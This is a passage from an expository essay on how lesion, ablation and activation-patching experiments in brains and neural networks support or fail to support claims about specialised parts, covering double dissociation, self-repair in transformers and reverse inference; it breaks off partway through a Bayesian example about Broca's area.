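| Partial double dissociation | 50, 70 | 70, 50 | The same, but both parts matter for both tasks |

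A double dissociation cannot occur if both tasks depend on a single resource and losing more of it never improves either score. Task 1 suffers more from damage to A, so damage to A must have removed more of the resource, but task 2 suffers more from damage to B, which implies the opposite. The reversed preference in the third row involves no such contradiction, because damage to B is worse for both tasks. Task 1 could be more robust than task 2 under slight damage and more fragile under severe damage.

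The argument rules out a single resource, but neuropsychologists have often drawn a stronger conclusion, that each task has its own module. *Commentary on Thomas* calls this "the standard logic of neuropsychological interpretation" and notes that the experimenter defines the categories. For example, researchers have inferred separate modules for living things and artefacts, and for abstract and concrete words.

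### Crossed deficits without separate modules

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean". They usually read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice". One patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern. In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) produced both patterns in a network that had no module for either kind of word.

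The network learned to read 40 words aloud, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact". Each word's meaning was a set of features, averaging 18.2 for concrete words and 4.7 for abstract ones. A direct pathway ran from the letters through a layer of intermediate units to the units for meaning. Clean-up units received the resulting pattern and pushed it toward the nearest meaning the network had learned. Plaut and Shallice removed random connections from one set at a time and averaged the results of 50 such lesions.

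| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

These scores meet the strict standard for a double dissociation. Plaut and Shallice explain them by a division of labour between the clean-up units and the direct pathway. Concrete words have many features, so they get strong support from the clean-up units, which can repair errors from a damaged direct pathway. Abstract words get less support and depend more on the direct pathway. When the clean-up units are badly damaged, the network has trouble with most concrete words, but the direct pathway can still handle many of the abstract ones.

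The scores alone are enough to infer that the two sets of connections contribute differently. But it would be wrong to call one of them the module for concrete words, because concrete and abstract words both use both pathways.

Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) weakened even the more modest conclusion. As Malharin and colleagues describe it, damage to each pathway usually caused one kind of deficit, but random damage to either could cause both kinds. They then tried a simpler network, with letters connected directly to meanings and the meaning units connected to each other. They made 100 damaged copies at each of eight levels of severity. When they removed connections between letters and meanings, most copies had larger errors on abstract words, but at every level some had larger errors on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units caused deficits only for concrete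 words.

If damage affects two kinds of word to a similar degree, random variation will still make some damaged copies of the network worse at one kind and some worse at the other, so selecting cases can mislead. Neuropsychologists also learn from rare patients selected for their unusual deficits, and they have traditionally accepted a single patient with the reverse pattern as enough for a double dissociation. Malharin's test was fairly lenient, however, because it compared how far the network's output was from the correct meaning without requiring the network to read one kind of word well.

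The simulations show that crossed deficits can occur without separate modules, but they do not show how often this happens. The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure "as an abstract principle", and that researchers must judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence.

### Whether the undamaged parts work as before

Inferring a part's function from a lesion also requires assuming that the rest of the system works as it did before. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza made this assumption explicit in the 1980s, stating it as the premise that a patient's performance reflects the normal system minus the damaged component, with no new processes created by the injury. If the remaining parts change how they work, the deficit no longer directly shows what the missing part did.

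The psychologist Richard Gregory had already raised this problem in 1961. He pointed out that removing a resistor can make a radio howl, but this does not mean the resistor's function is to suppress howls. The howl comes from the remaining parts, which now work under conditions they were not designed for.

Martha Farah made a similar case in 1994 with simulations. In a network she had built with James McClelland, some units represented what things look like and others what they are for. Damaging the visual units also impaired retrieval of the uses of living things, because the intact units for uses had relied on support from the visual units. Plaut (1994) argued instead, in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, that such networks count against strict modules but not against the assumption that damage has local effects.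 The two criticisms are compatible in principle, since a system can lack strict modules and have intact parts that depend on the damaged ones. Living brains can also compensate for an injury over time, which makes function harder to infer from damage.

### Selective units and important units

Researchers can ablate parts of an artificial network at several scales. To ablate a unit, they fix its activation at one value for every input, usually zero, although the choice of value can affect the result. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which gathers information from the text in its own way, and researchers ablate a head by setting its output to zero. They can also remove a single connection by setting its weight to zero.

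Since they can also record every unit, they can check whether the units with the clearest responses are the ones the network needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for image-recognition networks with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

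Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images grew. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. Selective units were also no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading. They also noted that the result might not hold for units selective for features such as textures or shapes, since they had measured selectivity for whole classes.

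Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the finding for overall accuracy but showed that ablating a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy for particular classes. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Such losses barely affect overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Ablating any one of more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class, and a unit's selectivity predicted its largest drop well.

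The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will often look substantial by chance, which is the multiple comparisons problem again. But chance would not explain why the classes that lost accuracy matched the unit's preferred images. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls mainly reduced accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect.

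Selectivity can indicate which inputs a unit matters for, even when it is a poor guide to how much the unit matters overall. But it does not always indicate even that. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most active features worked against the classification.

Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues found in 2018 that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed many units together rather than one at a time, which suggests that several units had been doing the same job. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units. They therefore penalised selectivity during training, a test that does not depend on damaging a finished network.

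### Aphasia tests for damaged language models

Counting wrong answers shows how badly damage has affected a language model, but not in what way. Clinicians describe patients in more detail, and Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied a clinical description to damaged models. They used five models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. Every lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer. Four of the possible matrices belong to attention (query, key, value and output) and three to the feed-forward layer (gate, up and down). If W is the original matrix, the damaged one is

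W̃ = W ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and M is a mask of ones and zeros. Each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise, so a severity of s = 0.25 removes about a quarter of the weights. They used severities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a happy childhood memory or to repeat the word "catastrophe". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test adapted to written text. This gave 112,426 scored outputs from 2,528 lesions.

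At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mixture of symptoms also differed. Roll and colleagues compared the two types of damage in the same model and layer at the same severity, and combined the differences across all symptoms into a distance:

distance = √(Σ (f_k − a_k)²)

where f_k and a_k are the rates of symptom k after feed-forward and attention damage. It was 3.73 percentage points, more than chance would explain, and 8.05 points when the lesion removed the whole matrix. After feed-forward damage, outputs were more often vague, formulaic or off topic. Roll and colleagues associate attention damage with problems of fluency and word form. But of the eight largest differences they list, only two survived a correction for testing 21 symptoms: unclear meaning and false starts. Both were more common after feed-forward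 damage, although false starts count as a fluency problem.

The difference also appears mainly in averages. Given the symptoms of a single lesion, a classifier correctly identified which of the two kinds of damage had caused them 55.3% of the time on models it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

Depth had a clearer effect. Damage to early layers did the most harm, and damage beyond about 70% of the way through the model did almost none. Problems with meaning and grammar peaked when early layers were damaged, while problems with word form and fluency peaked when the damage was around 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues tentatively suggest that later layers may deal with putting content into words because they are closer to the output. However, their map scales each symptom to its own maximum, and problems with word form occurred in only about 0.2% of outputs, so their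 peak rests on few cases.

The models' symptoms were mostly unlike those in AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech from people with aphasia and healthy controls. The table gives the average rate of the symptoms in each category for AphasiaBank narratives and for the models' free-text answers.

| Type of symptom | AphasiaBank | Damaged models | Undamaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
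| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word form | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, set phrases, off-topic text | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The undamaged models in the last column had nearly the same scores as the damaged ones, so most of the symptoms in these answers were not effects of the damage. Small models often repeat themselves when they always choose the most probable next token, as they did here. A symptom rate of 57% or 59% is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the lesions did. The difference between attention and feed-forward damage remained similar after subtracting the undamaged scores, so the symptoms of undamaged models do not explain it.

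The averages also include many lesions that had little effect, and the battery missed some severe ones. When Roll and colleagues removed the key matrices from the first 13 layers of Gemma, its answers became about 90% shorter, while removing the same number of weights at random did not shorten them. Yet the share of answers with at least one symptom was similar, at 80% after the targeted damage and 83% after the random damage, because the battery has no good category for an answer that has nearly disappeared.

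The models also differed from patients in how their symptoms combined. Of 306 human texts that speech-language pathologists had checked, 50 fitted the template of a classical aphasia syndrome, compared with none of 255 texts from models. Roll and colleagues conclude that the syndromes depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and would not arise in just any damaged language system. That is plausible, but the individual symptoms are weak evidence for it, because when a model from the Qwen family rescored some of the outputs, its agreement with Gemini's scores was barely above chance.

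### Human-like aphasia in damaged models

Other studies have reported a much closer resemblance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model sound like a person with aphasia. A classifier learned to distinguish healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and "model scrambles", the loops and stray symbols that damaged models often produce. The search then had three steps:

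1. Ablate each head separately and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier detects the target type of aphasia.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore any head that is not needed to stay above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, storytelling task and target. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the successes were not just classifier errors.

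This result does not contradict Roll's. Roll and colleagues damaged predetermined matrices, whereas this result came from searching for heads that, when damaged, gave the desired effect. Llama-2-7B, one of the models, has 1,024 attention heads, so the number of possible sets is enormous. Finding a set that produces speech like that in Broca's aphasia when damaged shows that the model can fail in this way, but not that those heads normally handle grammar. The sets for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, and the effects of the lesions carried over poorly to tasks outside the search.

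Fridriksson and colleagues disturbed the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, and had it name pictures and complete sentences. They had trained a separate statistical model on data from stroke patients to predict the location of brain damage from the proportions of different errors. They gave the statistical model the language model's errors and compared the predicted brain damage with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than chance in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions.

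This test is weak because both sides of the comparison depend on the same errors. If errors predict brain damage in patients, an invented set of errors within the human range should also predict damage like that of patients who make similar errors. The test therefore shows that the model's errors often fell within that range, but provides little evidence that any layer corresponds to a brain region. Fridriksson and colleagues say that the match does not imply a shared mechanism.

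If models had parts that corresponded to stages of human language processing, different studies should find them in similar places. The evidence so far is mixed. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which also used picture naming, found that damage to late layers led to invented words, whereas Roll and colleagues found invented words mostly after damage in the first half of the model. The studies used different tasks and models, so neither result refutes the other, but they do not show a common location.

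### Evidence for specialised parts

The best evidence for specialisation would come from damage that impairs one ability much more than others, does more harm than random damage of the same size, and affects a measure the researchers did not use to select the part. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this standard in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. In six models, they identified weights that were important for English, Chinese and French together, and others important mainly for one language. They then set the top 1% of each group to zero and tested how well the models' activations predicted brain scans of native speakers listening to a story.

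Removing the shared weights reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60%. This is weak evidence about specialisation, because the damage was so general. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million. Removing the weights for one language was more informative, since it mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language. The researchers had chosen the weights without using the brain scans, so their selection did not guarantee this result. But the weights were spread across every layer, so a specialised part of a network need not be in one place, unlike a damaged patch of cortex.

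Researchers can also strengthen the evidence by activating a part as well as silencing it. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) did both with units selective for faces. Suppressing them impaired face recognition, and increasing their activity made the model more likely to report faces whatever the image showed. The paper concludes that the units are necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces.

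Even so, both experiments show what a part affects but not what it computes. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role, since the same effect may be consistent with several accounts of what the part does. If a model drops words such as "the" and "of" after losing some attention heads, those heads might select the words, carry information about the sentence's structure, or just keep activations within the range that later layers can handle. To tell these accounts apart, researchers would have to predict how the damage would change activations between those heads and the output under each account, then measure those activations.

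## Compensation, redundancy and side effects of interventions

When a researcher removes part of a system, the response of the remaining parts can make the removed part seem less important than it is, or more important, as in Gregory's example of a radio that howls when a resistor is removed.

### Silencing an area and destroying it

An adult male zebra finch sings a learned courtship song that hardly varies. A brain area called HVC generates the song's timing and receives input from another area, Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected a drug to silence neurons in Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into the unstructured sounds of young birds just starting to learn. This result alone would probably suggest that Nif stores or produces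 part of the song.

But when Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds' songs were nearly normal when they began singing again two days later. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song by practising.

To find out what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the area, HVC's resting activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had largely regained its old pattern. In a simulation, neurons that adjusted their own firing thresholds after losing input from Nif produced a similar recovery, although other mechanisms could also explain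 what happened in the birds.

Silencing Nif had therefore disrupted HVC, which can produce the song without Nif once it has adjusted. Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in singing "permissive", because HVC normally needs Nif's input to work but gets no essential information from it. They call an area "instructive" if it provides information or a computation that the system cannot get elsewhere. They found the same discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the rats' timing, but rats first tested 5 to 10 days after permanent damage to the area performed well.

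Permanent damage can mislead in the other direction, because recovery may hide what the area used to do. A behaviour can also return without the original activity fully returning. In a later zebra finch study, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers blocked inhibitory neurons in HVC for a long period, and the song recovered more fully than the activity did.

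*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, points out that silencing tissue beyond the target area can inflate the deficit, while leaving some of the target intact can make the area look unimportant. In an artificial network, a researcher can ablate exactly the chosen units, but the ablation can still have off-target effects. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so later layers can't adjust to the loss over time. In this respect ablation resembles temporary inactivation with a drug more than a permanent lesion, and a large effect could mean only that later layers depend on the part's output staying within its usual range.

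### When either part is enough

While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in both the left and right halves of its premotor cortex predicts which movement it will make. Hu and colleagues describe three possible arrangements: each half maintains its own activity, both maintain it redundantly, or each depends on the other. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, distinguished between these arrangements by silencing one half or both.

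After one half was briefly silenced, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. This did not happen when both halves were silenced, so the silenced half must have recovered the plan from the other one. Cutting the fibres between the halves showed that each could also maintain the activity alone. The halves are therefore partly redundant, and the connection between them lets one correct the other.

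Researchers who had silenced only one half might have concluded that it did not matter for planning. Similarly, according to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, animals recover from losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements, but have lasting deficits if they lose both.

The smallest version of the problem has two parts, A and B, both normally active. The table compares an output that needs only one of them with an output that needs both.

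| Removed | Output needs A or B | Output needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

If the output needs A or B, removing either part does no damage, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. If the output needs both, each removal does 1 unit of damage. The individual effects then add up to 2, although removing both parts also does only 1 unit of damage. The difference is called the interaction:

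interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

It is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a real case of the first kind in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. After text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write this name to the output. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the right name's logit is on average 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

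### Self-repair within a single pass

Each head and layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, which the final step converts into logits. A researcher can therefore calculate a part's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of a given token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher ablates the part and lets all later layers recompute. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also removes information that later layers use.

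In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual statements. Ablating a layer usually lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

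Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text after removing single heads. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair partly offset the ablation of many later-layer heads in several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

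The repair happens within one forward pass and involves no learning. Researchers had earlier suggested that models acquire backups through dropout, a training method that switches off random units. McGrath's model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Some of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the vector by a scale factor that depends on its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S and S′ are the scale factors before and after the ablation,

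change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Almost 40% of the head's direct effect seems to have been repaired, although no other part has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of the direct effect in real models, but warn against treating this figure as precise.

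Compensation can also occur when removing one part stops a later part from opposing it. Suppose an early part adds x to a logit, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair by feed-forward layers to small sets of neurons that behave this way, although the neurons differed between prompts.

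### Opposition in the undamaged model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that existed before the ablation. They tested four language models on judging statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the answers. They moved these neurons' activations step by step from their normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

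The changes followed roughly straight lines, whereas a component that switches on only when the signal is lost should show no change at first and then a sudden rise. Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 worked against the neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

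This is good evidence against sudden switching in this task, but the task has a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This need not contradict the 30% estimate, because replacing a signal with its opposite, unlike removing it, need not shorten the vector.

Other recent work shows that layers often oppose each other in undamaged models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running vector. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. The pattern developed only later in training. It was absent in GPT-2, the family in which researchers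 first found backup heads, so it cannot explain every case of self-repair.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of compensation in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components outside a known group of suppressing heads. Some of those components might also be suppressing less than before, so the result doesn't rule out Ahmad's account. The paper also found compensation after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits. Rounding leaves the heads active, so compensation is not only an artefact of deleting them.

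A small total effect means different things depending on whether a backup took over or opposition disappeared when the part was removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes the hydra effect as overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the result. If a backup took over, the small effect understates what the removed part normally does. If only opposition disappeared, the small effect is accurate and the part's direct effect is misleading, because the part and the opposition it provoked together contributed just 0.3x.

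### The choice of replacement value

Researchers who ablate a component must replace its activation with some value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input. Each method can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce, and training does not ensure that the model handles such combinations sensibly.

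Setting a part's activation to zero may put it far outside its normal range. Replacing the activation with its mean may also produce a value that never normally occurs. For example, a unit that is always either 0 or 10 has a mean of 5. A value resampled from another input does occur normally, but alongside different activations elsewhere, so the replaced part may carry information about one sentence while the rest of the network still carries information about another.

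Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resample ablation on an attention head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation factor in every case, mean ablation in 98.75% of cases and resample ablation in 90.66%. For another head, which could affect the output only directly, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's own contribution to that logit was positive. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or changing only the connection under study instead of the head's whole output.

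Ahmad and colleagues put the three methods on one scale. For a pair of matching true and false statements, let m be the midpoint between a neuron's two activations, and Δ its activation for the other statement minus its activation for the current one. Replacing the current activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones.

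| Replacement | Dose for a true statement | Dose for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Mean of the two, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a false statement, 1 | −1 | 1 |

Here, zero ablation pushes a true statement past the usual value for a false one and doubles the signal for a false statement, rather than removing the signal. Mean ablation removes it only because the pair's midpoint equals the mean. For another pair with activations of 3.2 and 2.8, replacing the true statement's activation with the mean of 2 gives a dose of −5. Two studies that both report "ablating" a neuron may therefore have changed its signal in very different ways.

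### Activation patching

Activation patching uses resampling deliberately, with an input chosen to differ in one respect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, describes the procedure with facts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part, such as an attention head.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logits for Paris and Rome.
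3. Repeat the second run, but replace the part's activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the logits with those from step 2.

If patching a part raises the logit for Paris relative to the logit for Rome, that part carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks and affects the answer. Suppose the Paris logit minus the Rome logit is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second, and −1 in the second after patching. The patch has then produced 3/8 of the difference between the two runs.

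The result can depend on which run receives the patch. Suppose an output needs only one of two parts, A or B. If both are active, patching in an inactive A changes nothing. If both are inactive, patching in an active A produces the output. A therefore appears irrelevant in the first experiment and sufficient in the second. When an output needs both parts, inactivating A removes the output, but activating A alone doesn't restore it.

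Hu and colleagues note that results also vary with the method used to corrupt the input and the measure of success. Adding random noise to the subject's name, as some experiments do, is more likely to create unusual internal states than substituting another name. Measuring probabilities can also miss effects that are clear in the logits. If the correct answer already has a probability of 0.99, removing a part of the network that lowers its logit can raise the probability by at most 0.01, even if the logit rises considerably.

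### Patching through a dormant pathway

A researcher who suspects that a single direction holds a property can patch only that direction. If v is a vector of length 1, and h_A and h_B are the activations in the first and second runs, the new activation is

h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output without identifying anything the model normally uses. A network with three units is enough to see why. Let x be the input, and

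h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit alone determines the output. The first tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the pathway through it is dormant.

Suppose activations from a run with x = −1 are patched into a run with x = 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to −1, as if the input had been −1. Because v combines the two units, the difference in the first unit between the runs also changes the second, which activates the dormant pathway. Replacing the whole of the first unit, the whole of the second, or both leaves the output at 1, but a researcher who patched only along v could easily conclude that the network represents x in that direction.

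Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the name task and in the recall of facts. They also presented a case from the name task in which patching a direction worked as intended, and earlier analysis of the circuit supported this. Their test splits a direction into a part that can affect later components and a part that cannot. The explanation passes if patching only the first part still changes the output. In the small network, that part is the second unit, and patching it alone does not change the output.

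In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit example still shows that the problem can occur, so the disagreement is about how often it occurs and how to recognise it. One warning sign, also present in the example, is that intervening on a direction changes the output more than replacing the entire component does.

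### Locating a fact and editing it

If part of a model stores a fact, changing that part seems a natural way to change the fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for facts in language models. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored activations one place at a time, and found that restoring those in the middle feed-forward layers was especially effective at recovering the right answer. They then edited the weights of a middle layer to make the model state a different fact.

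In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit. They edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. When the edit replaced one fact with another, tracing did not usefully indicate the best layer to edit. In one variant of the editing problem, tracing results were related to edit success, but the layer's position was still a far better predictor.

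In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) suggest that researchers may have misjudged what the middle layers do because they had located a causal effect without working out how the model produces the answer step by step. Makelov and colleagues propose, more specifically, that some edits may work by activating a dormant pathway, which would let them succeed at layers that do not store the fact.

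The two experiments also test different things. Tracing identifies places where restoring the original activation is enough to recover the old answer, while an edit only has to add a strong enough signal for the new answer somewhere before the output. A tracing result could therefore accurately describe how the model normally recalls a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit it.

### Designs that test a part's role

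To establish a part's causal role, not just its causal relevance, researchers need to measure more than the final output. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* reports such measurements in mice that had learned when to lick for a reward. Activity in the premotor cortex built up before the lick, as expected of a timer. Silencing the area delayed the lick, but perhaps by interfering with the movement rather than the timing.

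If the area helps keep time, silencing it should stop the build-up, which should continue from about where it left off when the silencing ends. If the area only receives the time from elsewhere, its activity should jump ahead to where it would have been without the silencing. The researchers recorded the area's activity as well as the licking, and concluded that silencing pauses the timer. Silencing the area for 0.6 seconds shifted the lick by 0.47 seconds on average. They had to keep the silencing brief because cortical neurons can fire strongly when it ends and trigger a movement. This rebound grew over the sessions, so they analysed only the first two days.

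Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups in language models makes a similarly specific prediction. A backup should become more important after the main part is gone, so they measure

growth = damage from removing B after A is gone − damage from removing B alone

In the A-or-B example the growth is 1 − 0 = 1, whereas for an irrelevant part it is 0. No measurement of single parts in the intact model is guaranteed to distinguish the two, since neither has any effect there. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the growth was specific to the loss of the name movers. When they removed the name movers and held the heads they had found at their original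 outputs, the margin between the names dropped sharply, which confirms that changes in these heads had compensated for the loss.

This shows that the heads act as backups, but not what they compute. Rushing and Nanda tested that more directly by giving the backup heads the vectors that the name movers normally receive as input, and the backup heads began copying names too. The experiment is equivalent to zeroing every layer in between, so it has the drawbacks of zero ablation. But the backup heads also copied names in some ordinary text without any ablation.

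## Inferring a process or concept from what is active

A brain scan often shows activity in a region where the experimenters did not expect it. A common way to explain such activity is to look up what the region did in earlier studies. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Region Z was active when people did task A in this study.
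2. In other studies, region Z was active when people used mental process X.
3. Therefore people use process X when they do task A.

Inferring a mental process from brain activity is called reverse inference, because ordinary experiments engage a known process and observe which regions respond. Poldrack found this reasoning in nearly every brain-imaging paper, including his own, usually as a remark about an unexpected result. Sometimes a study's main conclusion depended on it. In one experiment, people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, and the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another study, the striatum of rats was more active when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

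The argument is not deductively valid unless region Z is active only when people use process X. It can still provide evidence, and Poldrack showed how to calculate how strong that evidence is.

### Broca's area and language

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a process X is present when a region is active:

P(X | active) = P(active | X) P(X) / [P(active | X) P(X) + P(active | not X) P(not X)]

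P(X) is the prior probability that the task engages the process, judged before seeing the scan. Poldrack estimated the other quantities for language and Broca's area from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how many comparisons reported activity inside a 20 mm cube in the left frontal lobe.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
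| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

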